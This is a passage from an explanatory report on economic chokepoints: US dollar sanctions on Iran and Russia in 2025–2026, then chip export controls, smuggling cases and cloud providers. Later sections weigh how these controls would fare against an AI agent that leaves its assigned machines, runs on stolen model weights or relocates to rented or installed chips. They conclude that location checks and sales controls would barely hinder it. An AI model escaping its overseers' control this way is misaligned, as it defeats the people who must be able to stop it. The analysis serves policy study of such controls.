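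Russia also paid more for what it got. Economists at the Bank of Finland compared the prices of export-controlled goods that China sold to Russia and to other countries. Between 2021 and 2024, prices rose by 87% for Russia and by 9% for everyone else. Most of that period came before the order, so the increase reflects the whole burden of sanctions, including sellers' power over a buyer with few alternatives as well as the banks' fear of losing their dollar accounts.

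Much of the remaining business moved to banks with less to lose from American sanctions. Some Russian importers paid agents a few percent of each transaction to route money through companies in third countries. Others used VTB's branch in Shanghai or small banks near the Russian border, which had few American dealings. Western governments then imposed sanctions on some of these small banks. In January 2025 the Treasury blacklisted Keremet Bank in Kyrgyzstan for helping a Russian bank that serves the defence industry. That July the European Union banned dealings with two rural banks in Heilongjiang, the Chinese province on the Russian border. Both were tiny, but China retaliated a few weeks later against two banks in Lithuania.

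### Operation Economic Outcast

In late February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. China buys 80% to 90% of Iran's exported oil, so Washington could not use banks to cut off Iran's income without involving Chinese ones. In April the Treasury blacklisted one of China's largest private refiners, Hengli Petrochemical (Dalian), for buying Iranian oil. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said the United States had written to two Chinese banks, which he did not name, to warn them about secondary sanctions.

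On 2 May China's commerce ministry responded by ordering companies to disregard American sanctions on Hengli and four other refiners, the first use of China's 2021 blocking rules. Just before that, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *China asks banks to pause new loans to US-sanctioned refiners*, the financial regulator had verbally told the country's largest banks not to make new yuan loans to the same refiners, though the banks could leave existing loans in place. Reuters (2026) could not immediately verify the account. If it is right, China's blocking policy was more workable than Europe's, because China defied Washington in public while its most exposed banks quietly complied.

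Bessent announced Operation Economic Outcast on 24 August. The Treasury blacklisted nearly 60 companies, people and ships. It also named five more sectors of Iran's economy in which it could sanction anyone merely for operating: digital assets, technology, gold, aviation and shipping. Bessent made a larger threat to foreign countries, saying that each would receive a timetable for ending its Iranian business and that the Treasury would act against those that missed it. According to Mint's *Bessent on Iran sanctions*, he promised to remove from the dollar system "any entity that facilitates money laundering on behalf of Iran".

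He did not do this at once. NDTV's *US' Iran D-Day Threat Hinges On Willingness To Hit China* quotes him as saying, when questioned about the delay, that he wanted to let everyone "remedy bad behavior", and asking, "Why would I want to blow up the global financial system?" He declined to name any Chinese targets and said he preferred quiet diplomacy, but insisted that nobody was beyond the reach of American sanctions.

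China refused the same day. Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that cooperation between China and Iran should not face interference and repeated China's opposition to "illegal unilateral sanctions" (Tang and Amiri 2026, *Trump's new economic squeeze on Iran has a big challenge*). On 27 August Russia and Pakistan also said that they were not bound by the sanctions. India did not commit itself. By early September, according to the Mondaq briefing, Washington had taken no action against the countries that refused.

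Bessent said that the UAE had suspended trade and financial dealings with Iran, and Britain and the European Union endorsed the campaign. But the blocking statute was still in force, so a European firm could not lawfully leave Iran in order to obey sanctions that its own government now supported.

### Banque Misr and the rounds that followed

The first bank targeted in the campaign was Egypt's state-owned Banque Misr. On 28 August FinCEN proposed a section 311 ban, the measure it had used against Banco Delta Asia, on the bank's five UAE branches. It alleged that between January 2024 and June 2026 the branches had processed about $1.8 billion for 103 companies that might belong to Iranian "shadow banking" networks. These networks consist of exchange houses in Iran and front companies abroad that hold accounts and make payments for Iranian firms. National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes to Designate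 Banque Misr UAE* reports that the branches had access to dollars through three American banks.

FinCEN took comments until 1 October, and meanwhile the branches could keep clearing dollars. Lawyers writing on Mondaq (2026) think the Treasury chose this slower route because Egypt and the UAE are American allies and an immediate blacklisting of Egypt's second-largest bank could have hurt the Egyptian economy. The ban would cover only the UAE branches, which made up less than 5% of the bank's assets and income, as the rating agency Fitch pointed out in EnterpriseAM's *How correspondent banking works* (2026).

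The proposal still worked quickly. The UAE's central bank ordered an urgent examination of the branches, and on 22 September Banque Misr and the National Bank of Egypt announced that the National Bank of Egypt would take them over. The central bank had given preliminary approval, according to Khaleej Times' *National Bank of Egypt to take over Banque Misr's UAE branches* (2026). The effect was harsher in 2018, when FinCEN proposed the same measure against ABLV, a Latvian bank. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and within ten days of the proposal the European Central Bank declared ABLV failing or likely to fail.

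Banque Misr's branches were a small part of the problem that FinCEN described. FinCEN estimated that about $9 billion of suspected Iranian shadow banking passed through American correspondent accounts in 2024, or $750 million a month. The branches' $1.8 billion over 30 months averages $60 million a month, about 8% of FinCEN's monthly figure. Their suspect customers can also apply for accounts elsewhere.

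The Treasury announced more measures over the next three months. National Law Review lists the financial targets up to 1 October, and press and law-firm reports cover the later rounds.

| Date in 2026 | Target | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 4 September | Golden Global Investment Bank in Turkey, and two subsidiaries | Blacklisting |
| 10 September | An exchange house and a financial company in Lebanon, and a trading company in the UAE | Blacklisting |
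| 14 September | VTB, the Russian bank | Second blacklisting |
| 17 September | BitBank, an Iranian digital-asset exchange, and a developer of digital-asset systems | Blacklisting |
| 1 October | A7, a payment network with Russian links | Blacklisting, and a proposed ban on payments involving six of its UAE companies |
| 5 October | Any foreign bank still dealing with sanctioned Iranian banks | Warning of action at any time, without notice |
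| 8 October | 17 ships that carried Iranian oil, by the Treasury's account | Blacklisting |
| 15 October | An Iraqi bank, two Iranian offshore banks and a Cuban bank | Blacklisting |
| 20 November | Middlemen in Iran's oil sales | Blacklisting |
| 23 November | 22 companies and institutions and eight people, including Iran's official currency and gold exchange | Blacklisting |

VTB is by far the largest bank on the list, but the United States had already blacklisted it in February 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, so American banks had no accounts left to close. According to a briefing on Mondaq (2026), most of the banks the Treasury has blacklisted in recent years had already lost most of their international business. The briefing also considers the campaign's sanctions up to mid-September narrower than those of 2025, although Bessent called the announcement an "economic D-Day".

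The action against A7 shows how a network built to evade one set of sanctions can be used to evade another. Russian interests had built A7 to get around sanctions on Russia, and the Treasury says that Iran's central bank and Revolutionary Guards used it too. According to the Treasury, the network's companies posed as ordinary traders and used false invoices and customs papers to move money for sanctioned clients. They processed more than $17 billion between January 2025 and June 2026.

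The October rounds reached banks that still had business to lose. The Treasury accused an Iraqi bank, the International Development Bank for Investment and Finance, of giving Iran access to dollars. It gave the bank's other customers and partners some time to close out their dealings, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *US Targets Iranian Financial And Charity Networks Under Operation Economic Outcast* (2026). The State Department blacklisted a Cuban bank, Banco Internacional de Comercio, for serving an Iranian bank since at least 2022.

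The campaign's effect is hard to judge. In November Bessent described Iran's economy as "underwater" and its leaders as panicked, but nobody has independently verified the Treasury's figures, according to Gulf News' *'Buried the head of the snake'*. An American naval blockade was also stopping Iran's oil exports at the time. The Treasury said that Iran had not loaded any oil onto ships since August, according to Klein (2026), in *'Iran's Leaders Are Panicking'*. Losing those exports would leave Iran short of foreign currency whatever its bankers did.

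FinCEN's estimates provide little evidence that earlier pressure reduced the flow through banks. In November it put suspected shadow banking between January 2025 and August 2026 at $14.7 billion, or about $735 million a month. That is almost the same as the $750 million a month in 2024, although the Trump administration had been tightening sanctions since early 2025. The two estimates may not measure the same things, and neither covers the months after the campaign began.

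The Treasury claims that some of the middlemen who collect Iran's oil money have kept it for themselves. This fits the economics of evasion, because an Iranian exporter who hides behind a front company in Dubai can hardly sue when that company disappears with the payment. Such theft raises the cost of the route even when no enforcer finds the route.

### Banks too large to cut off

In section 311 cases and secondary sanctions, the United States has mostly cut off small banks. The clearest example is Bank of Kunlun, which lost its American accounts in 2012. China had routed Iranian payments through it to keep its largest banks out of danger. American firms lost almost nothing when it was cut off, because it did little business with them. In 2017 FinCEN cut off Bank of Dandong, a small bank on the North Korean border.

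The same order against the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC) would affect the largest bank in the world, with more than $6 trillion in assets. American importers pay Chinese suppliers through it, and American banks lend to it and trade with it every day. A small disruption in 2023 gave some idea of the consequences. Hackers disabled ICBC's New York brokerage, which could not settle some trades in US government bonds and owed one American bank about $9 billion until its parent sent money. An American ban would affect the whole bank at once, and permanently.

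China could also retaliate. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, quoted by NDTV, said it could limit exports of critical minerals and medicines. In Lithuania's case, China retaliated on behalf of two rural banks.

The United States has lifted sanctions before when a target turned out to be too important. In April 2018 it blacklisted the Russian aluminium company Rusal, a major global supplier. The price of aluminium jumped, European manufacturers complained, and the Treasury repeatedly postponed the measures before lifting them in January 2019. In September 2019 it blacklisted a tanker subsidiary of COSCO, the Chinese state shipping group, for carrying Iranian oil. Charterers avoided the subsidiary's ships, the cost of hiring a tanker rose to several times its usual level, and the United States lifted the sanction four months later.

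Size gives only partial protection. In 2022 the United States cut off VTB and Sberbank, two of the largest banks in Russia, but it exempted energy payments through them until 2025 to avoid a jump in oil and gas prices. It made BNP Paribas pay nearly $9 billion in penalties but did not close the bank's American accounts. Size protects a target most when its government is willing and able to hurt the United States in return.

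But China's largest banks have mostly obeyed American sanctions. The Business Times notes that they have complied with measures against Iran, North Korea and even senior officials in Hong Kong. They do so because, under the rule described earlier, a bank drops a client when the chance of punishment times the cost of that punishment exceeds the profit from the client. The figures below are invented.

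| Bank | Yearly profit from the forbidden trade | Loss if cut off | Chance of it in a year | Expected loss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional bank with some dollar business | $2 million | $200 million | 5% | $10 million | Stops |
| Bank with almost no dollar business | $20 million | $5 million | 50% | $2.5 million | Continues |
| Giant bank | $50 million | $100 billion | 0.1% | $100 million | Stops |
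| Giant bank that thinks the threat is a bluff | $50 million | $100 billion | 0.01% | $10 million | Continues |

A giant bank has so much to lose that it may obey a threat it thinks is almost certainly empty. Its obedience is fragile because it depends on whether the bank puts the chance of punishment at one in a thousand or one in ten thousand. Repeated threats that Washington does not carry out could lower that estimate. An order from Beijing to continue the targeted business could also lower it, especially if Beijing promised to retaliate for any punishment.

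The table also shows how a government can defeat the threat without risking its giant banks, by putting all of the forbidden trade through a bank like the one in the second row. Punishing that bank has no effect, so to stop the trade the United States would have to punish the large banks or the government behind it, which it has avoided doing. Sun Yun of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, predicted in August that China would trim its purchases of Iranian oil enough to look cooperative without cutting its ties to Iran. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, which favours a harder line, thought Beijing was betting that Washington would not risk Xi Jinping's state visit in September by sanctioning a major Chinese firm. None of the banks reported in the campaign's rounds up to late November was Chinese, though the Treasury did blacklist smaller companies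 in mainland China and Hong Kong.

### Whether use wears the tool out

In a 2016 speech, Treasury Secretary Jack Lew warned that business would move to other currencies if the United States made access to the dollar depend too much on its foreign policy. Ten years later, the evidence is mixed.

China has built the most developed alternative. Its Cross-Border Interbank Payment System, CIPS, opened in 2015 and settles payments in yuan, much as CHIPS does in dollars. It handled about 175 trillion yuan (roughly $24 trillion) in 2024, 43% more than in 2023. China now makes and receives more than half of its cross-border payments in yuan. Russian officials say that more than 90% of their trade with China is in yuan or roubles. Iran's currency and gold exchange, which the Treasury blacklisted in November, helps Iranian firms trade in yuan and roubles, according to Israel National News' *Trump administration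 targets Iran's financial lifeline with new sanctions*.

Sanctions are only one reason for this growth. Chinese firms save money by using their own currency, and other countries have similar reasons to avoid the dollar. The African Export-Import Bank plans to connect its payment system to Egypt's so that African firms can pay one another without going through an American bank. EnterpriseAM attributes the plan to cost and delay, and Egypt is not under American sanctions.

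Other measures have barely moved. The Federal Reserve's index of international currency use combines reserves, currency trading and international borrowing. EnterpriseAM gives its latest values as 64.9 for the dollar, 23.9 for the euro and 3.1 for the yuan. In the 2025 survey by the Bank for International Settlements, the dollar was on one side of 89% of currency trades, slightly more than in 2022, while the yuan's share rose from 7% to 8.5%. CHIPS settles more than $2 trillion a day, so it handles about as much in twelve working days as CIPS did in all of 2024.

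Central bank reserves are the best evidence for a slow decline in the dollar's dominance. The dollar made up more than 70% of them around 2000 and about 57% in late 2025, according to the International Monetary Fund. But Serkan Arslanalp, Barry Eichengreen and Chima Simpson-Bell found in *The Stealth Erosion of Dollar Dominance* (2022) that only about a quarter of the shift had gone into the yuan. The rest went into the currencies of smaller economies such as Australia, Canada and South Korea. A government that fears American sanctions gains little protection from holding Australian dollars, because Australia usually joins those sanctions.

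These figures are good evidence that the dollar will not lose its central role soon. They are much weaker evidence about whether sanctions still work, because an evader does not need the rest of the world to leave the dollar. China bought roughly 1.4 million barrels of Iranian oil a day in 2025. At $60 a barrel, that is about $31 billion a year, or just over 0.1% of what passed through CIPS in 2024. A payment system can therefore easily handle Iran's oil trade while being far too small to rival the dollar.

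A payment route that avoids the dollar is useful only if sellers can spend the money they receive. Iran can spend yuan easily on Chinese goods but less easily elsewhere, which is why its companies still want dollars and dirhams, and why $14.7 billion of suspected business was still passing through the networks that FinCEN watches. The United States therefore keeps some power over Iran as long as the yuan is a poor substitute for the dollar. When trade does move to yuan, the United States loses information as well as the power to block payments. A yuan payment between a refiner and an oil seller, on the books of two Chinese banks, leaves no record in New York for the Treasury to subpoena.

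## Chip supply as a point of control, 2022 to 2026

In October 2022, the United States began restricting exports to China of the processors that train and run advanced AI models. Chinese AI companies could not replace these chips as easily as Chinese refiners could replace dollars with yuan to buy Iranian oil when dollars became risky. AI agents also need chips, so chip supply is an obvious candidate for controlling agents too.

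### Three firms and four properties

Nvidia, in California, designs most AI chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) puts its share of the market for data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), the main kind of AI chip, at over 90%. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of Nvidia's chips and most of its competitors'. To make the most advanced ones, TSMC needs machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds them. The technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a newcomer could not quickly replace ASML.

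Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can control computing power more easily than data or algorithms, because it has four properties.

1. It is detectable. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in one place, with a power supply and cooling equipment that are hard to hide.
2. It is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published model or algorithm at almost no cost.
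3. It is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and measure how fast they are.
4. Its supply is concentrated in a few firms.

The first two properties help less against an agent than against a company training a model. Sastry and colleagues concede that running one copy of a finished model takes so little computing power that finding the computer would be extremely difficult. When Nvidia sells a chip, it also passes the power to exclude users to the buyer, whereas a New York bank handles every dollar payment its foreign client makes and can refuse the next one.

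### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the export controls. They apply to an American product wherever it goes, so a Malaysian firm that lawfully bought a restricted server would still need a licence to send it on to China.

Most Nvidia chips do not pass through the United States before they are first sold. BIS claims authority over them through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology. TSMC designs its production around American software and machinery, so a covered chip that it makes in Taiwan needs an American licence to be shipped to Shanghai. The link to the United States is as indirect as in the dollar-clearing cases, and China calls both forms of control "long-arm jurisdiction". TSMC complies because it depends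 on American suppliers and customers, just as foreign banks depend on dollar clearing.

### The rules from October 2022 to May 2026

The rule of 7 October 2022 required a licence to export chips to China if they exceeded limits on both calculating speed and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as its best chips but exchanged data slowly enough to be sold to China without a licence. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

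BIS replaced the test in October 2023 with one that the H800 failed. Its main measure is total processing performance, which is how many trillion calculations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,980 trillion calculations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The H20, which Nvidia then designed for China, scores about 2,400.

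The 2023 rules also covered Chinese companies that bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, since 17 November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. A sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needs a licence. Exporters have to find out who really owns the buyer, as banks do under FATCA when a private company holds an account.

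In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for these chips worldwide. The Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce the rule and promised a replacement. A year later no replacement had appeared, and exporters could not tell whether the headquarters test still applied, because the Diffusion Rule had moved it to another part of the regulations. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that it did. Until further notice, the guidance also allowed genuine data-centre operators to keep using and servicing the chips they already had (Rosenbaum and Levitt 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*).

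Meanwhile, BIS had relaxed the rules for China itself. From 15 January 2026 it stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips scoring below 21,000, and began to review applications case by case. The H200 qualifies, while Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000, does not. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits shipments of a chip to China to half of what American customers have received. It also requires an independent American laboratory to test samples, and the Chinese buyer to check its own customers and block unauthorised remote use. President Trump said the government would also take 25% of sales.

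The easier review covers only buyers located in China or Macau. BIS still refuses by default to license the same chips for a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, so the company may have a better chance of getting a licence for Shanghai than for Singapore.

### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

Smugglers usually buy through a third country. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Transformer that a shell company or distributor in a place like Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China (*Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*). The shell company then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 at once. Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000.

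Figures from court cases are firmer but partial. In November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments said they had charged 17 people in six investigations into smuggling semiconductors worth billions of dollars, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*. In one of the latest cases, on 1 October, American authorities arrested a man accused of sending China more than $300 million of servers with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore. Singapore has charged a company director over 917 servers that two firms bought in 41 transactions. If each server held the usual eight chips, they contained about 7,300 in total. Nvidia calls the known diversion "insignificant" compared with the computing power China already has.

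The Megaspeed case has drawn the most attention. The Singapore company began in 2023 as the offshore arm of a Chinese gaming firm. It committed to buy about $2 billion of Nvidia chips, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, and sold computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies. Renting chips to Chinese customers over a network generally broke no American rule until BIS restricted it in November 2026. Investigators have instead been asking who owned Megaspeed and whether it physically sent chips to China.

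The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. The department did not add Megaspeed to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, until 23 November 2026, when it also listed six other companies, including a Singapore unit of Alibaba. By then the case was front-page news because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned over affairs, including one with Megaspeed's former head, Alice Huang (no relation). Nvidia's board reinstated him on the day of the listing.

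No one has proven that Megaspeed diverted any chips. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024 over suspected transfer* notes that the authorities had announced no charges against it by mid-November. Megaspeed and Alibaba deny wrongdoing, and Malaysia's prime minister said there was no evidence that the hardware had left his country. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Alice Huang had helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia shipments to Chinese companies. At roughly $37,500 a chip, server included, that would be about 200,000 chips. Nobody has confirmed the figure, and a Chinese company may keep its chips outside China.

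Chris McGuire, a former White House export-control official, said the listing would barely affect Megaspeed, because Commerce had left out the footnote that usually extends a listing to foreign-made goods, and TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. BIS replied that exporting advanced AI chips to Megaspeed was now unlawful wherever the chips were made. BIS seems to be right, since a separate foreign direct product rule already covers advanced AI chips worldwide, as Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains.

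Jensen Huang said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. On 1 December 2026 he testified to House committee leaders behind closed doors, and accounts of what he conceded differ slightly. The Korea Times' *US lawmaker says Nvidia chief acknowledged some chips 'diverted' to China* (2026) quotes a statement in which Representative Gregory Meeks said Huang agreed that some Nvidia chips had been diverted. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that Meeks said Huang acknowledged that American AI chips had reached China but did not specifically say they were Nvidia's. Huang said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any chips.

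### Chinese chips

Chinese companies make a growing share of the country's AI chips, and smuggled chips add to the supply. Reuters reported in 2026, citing IDC figures, that Chinese companies supplied about 41% of the roughly four million AI processor cards sold in China in 2025, and Nvidia about 55%. Bloomberg reported that Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier, planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. The 910C's rated speed is about four-fifths that of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022.

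Chinese factories make these chips with older equipment instead of ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which raises the cost per working chip and limits output. McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations and a supporter of the controls, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei would produce about 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026. A bill introduced in April 2026, the MATCH Act, would restrict the older equipment too. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026), it would give American allies 150 days to adopt matching restrictions before Washington imposed its own on their companies.

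In a contest between countries, 4% is a large handicap, but it matters much less for an agent, which needs only a few machines. Developers recommend about sixteen chips for each copy of a large model, so 600,000 Huawei chips could run 37,500 copies at once.

### New sales and installed chips

Sales controls affect new chips, but a relocating AI agent needs only some of those already installed. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in January 2026 that the AI chips sold so far had the combined computing capacity of more than 15 million H100s, and that this capacity was doubling about every seven months. If that pace held, it reached the equivalent of around 40 million H100s by late November.

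If every chip maker in the world stopped selling that day, the stock would shrink only as chips failed or their owners scrapped them. Meta reported that when it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. That is 1.3% of the chips, or about 9% a year, which probably overstates permanent failures because restarting a chip often fixes the fault. The table uses 9% and, in case owners retire old chips faster than that, 20%.

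| Years after the halt | Left if 9% go each year | Left if 20% go each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 million | 40 million |
| 1 | 36 million | 32 million |
| 3 | 30 million | 20 million |
| 5 | 25 million | 13 million |
| 10 | 16 million | 4 million |

Even the smallest figure, four million H100s, would be enough to run 200,000 copies of a very large model at twenty H100s per copy. The halt would make computing power more expensive, and owners might guard it better, but agents would still have somewhere to run for many years.

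A company trying to train the next leading model would feel the halt much sooner. With capacity doubling every seven months, it might expect the world's stock to more than triple in a year, but the stock would instead shrink by about 9%. Chip controls can therefore slow a rival's AI industry while having very little effect on an existing program.

The May 2026 guidance made the same distinction in law by requiring licences for new chips while letting data centres keep using old ones. BIS could have ordered operators to stop using the old chips, but it would then have had to find the chips and persuade other governments to help enforce the order.

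### What it takes to run an open-weight model

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters the developer has published, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. The main requirement is memory, because the chips have to hold all the parameters. A rough minimum is

memory = number of parameters × bytes used for each.

DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, slightly too little to hold them. Eight H200s have about 1,130 gigabytes, which leaves room for the text the model is working on. Developers can also shrink a model by storing its parameters less precisely, which usually reduces its quality slightly. The figures below combine this arithmetic with developers' documentation for models they published in 2025.

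| Model | Parameters | Hardware for one copy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | A computer with 16 gigabytes of memory |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | One chip with 80 gigabytes, such as an H100 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | One server with eight H200s |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | Sixteen H200s or H20s |

The larger of OpenAI's two models could run on a single chip, and OpenAI said it came close to the company's own o4-mini, then a recent commercial model, on reasoning tests. Moonshot, a Chinese company, listed the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with American limits, as suitable for running its Kimi K2 model. Export rules based on chip speed were never meant to stop people from running models on slower chips.

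One server can also handle many users at once, so the number of copies understates how many agents the hardware could support. Stronger models tend to be larger, though, and an agent running on a stolen copy of a leading closed model might need several servers, which would still be a negligible part of the installed stock. Sastry and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about small deployments in general, and recommend that governments control large-scale development, where they can see the chips.

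### Checking where a chip is

Chip makers could help enforcers watch the installed stock by checking where each chip is. The check relies on the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A signal that goes to a chip and back therefore covers at most 150 kilometres of distance for each millisecond it takes:

greatest possible distance = 150 km × round-trip time in milliseconds.

Suppose a data centre in Johor, in Malaysia, has a licence for a batch of chips.

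1. A trusted server in Singapore, at a known location, sends a chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its maker built into it, and sends it back. The signature shows which chip answered.
3. The server measures the delay. If the reply took 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 kilometres of Singapore.

Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is about 1,950 kilometres away, so a chip there would take at least 13 milliseconds to reply. Signals travel through cables at about two-thirds of the speed of light and seldom take the shortest path, so a chip is closer than the limit calculated from its reply time. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive faster than light would allow.

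A slow reply proves very little about where a chip is. If the reply takes 20 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 kilometres, a range that includes both Johor and Shenzhen, and network congestion could have caused the delay. The method is also less reliable near a border. Hanoi is about 150 kilometres from China, a round trip of one millisecond, and the chip may need longer than that just to sign its reply. If somebody extracted the secret key, a computer in Johor could reply for a chip in Shenzhen. If the owner disconnects the chip, it sends no reply, though inspectors could treat a prolonged lack of replies as a reason to visit.

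Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software is already a version of this. It combines the chip's built-in certificate with network delays and other readings from the chip. On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang's testimony, Nvidia said it would require some specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use the tool, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs, probably about 1% or less of installed capacity.

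Location checks are better suited to detecting smuggled chips than to controlling agents. If an agent moved its work to a server in Johor, the chips in that server would not have moved, so they would pass the check.

### The bills in Congress and the objections

By early December 2026 Congress was deciding which chip bills to attach to the annual defence bill, which it almost always passes.

| Bill | What it would do | Progress |
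|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to detect whether exported chips have been diverted | Passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee 42 to 0 in March 2026 |
| Export licence bill by Representative Brian Mast | Set speed limits for chip exports in law and let Congress block a licence | Passed the same committee 42 to 2 in January 2026 |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines | Passed the Senate in May 2026 |
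| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict older chipmaking machines | Introduced in April 2026 |

The House committee's text of the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department choose which of several methods to require, including on-site audits, so a company could comply without any signal from the chip. ZDNet Korea reports that existing security practices may count and that the department could waive some of the requirements. The bill is weaker than much of the coverage suggests, including Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which reported that it would mandate location verification.

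Rehman (2026), who says she has no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the act's text calls for "periodic" rather than random audits, so a smuggler could borrow chips for the day of an audit. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement.

Chip makers object that even this goes too far. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that of course they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He has nothing from them in writing and Nvidia did not comment, but the company's own tool makes his account believable. In September the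 Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, concluded that signal checks would also be the cheapest method, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about whether location features could give the United States a back door into Chinese systems, which Nvidia denies. A location check that only measures delay reveals little about what a chip is doing. But customers outside the United States have to trust the software that runs the check, and may reasonably prefer a slower chip from a supplier that the US government cannot command. The check would then speed up the switch to other suppliers, which weakens US control over chip supply.

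Foster plans to go further next year with a bill that would require each advanced processor to verify its licence before connecting. Chip makers would then have a continuing hold on their customers, much as a correspondent bank does, because a buyer would need permission to keep using a chip as well as to buy one. Such a system could shut down a server that an agent had taken over, provided somebody had noticed the agent and knew which server it was on. It would also be a tempting target for hackers, and it would give whoever controlled the licences power over hospitals, banks and foreign governments that depend on the chips. The chips already installed, equivalent to tens of millions of H100s, would be largely outside the system unless their makers could add the check through software and persuade the owners to install it.

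## Cloud providers as a point of control, 2021 to 2026

A cloud provider keeps its chips and rents out time on them, so unlike a chip seller, it can monitor a customer's account throughout the rental and end the rental at any moment. A New York bank has similar control over a foreign client. The US government began planning rules for cloud providers in 2021 because of hackers. In November 2026 it limited how much computing power data centres abroad may rent to Chinese companies. An AI agent that left its assigned machines would need other machines to run on, and rented ones are the easiest to get.

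### What a provider can see and switch off

Suppose a small software company wants to rent a server with eight H200 chips, enough to run one copy of DeepSeek's R1 model.

1. The company opens an account with an email address, a phone number and a payment card.
2. It orders the server through a web page or a program. The provider's software picks a free machine, gives the company a key to it and starts charging.
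3. While the server runs, the provider records the hours, how hard the chips work, how much data goes in and out, and the network addresses from which the company logs in.
4. If the provider disables the account, its software stops the machine and the key no longer works.

The provider can do all this without reading the company's files. In August 2025, for example, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands. Microsoft said that it did not look at the unit's content. It found evidence in its own business records that supported parts of the report, and in September it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. Microsoft could end the service immediately but took weeks to decide, and by then, according to The Guardian, the unit had already moved the recordings elsewhere,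 which took only days.

### Which checks need the customer's data

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues propose that governments use "compute providers", their term for cloud companies and other owners of large data centres, much as they already use banks and airlines. An airline checks passengers' identities, keeps records and refuses to board some people. The researchers want compute providers to do the same with companies that develop or deploy the most advanced AI models, and to protect those models from theft.

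They asked which checks a provider could already make with the billing and technical data it routinely collects. The last column of the table applies their answers to a single agent on one rented server, a case they did not study.

| Check | Does it work now? | What it would reveal about one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity verification: who is the customer? | Probably, if the process is strict and limited to large customers | Who opened the account |
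| Compute accounting: how much computing has the customer used? | Yes, for large jobs | An amount too small to notice |
| Workload classification: is the customer training a model or running one? | Probably, for large jobs | That the server is running a model, like many others |
| Detailed verification: which code, model or data is the customer using? | Only if the provider looks at the customer's code or data | Which model it is, and perhaps what it is doing |

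Compute accounting is mostly multiplication:

operations = number of chips × top speed of each × seconds × share of top speed reached.

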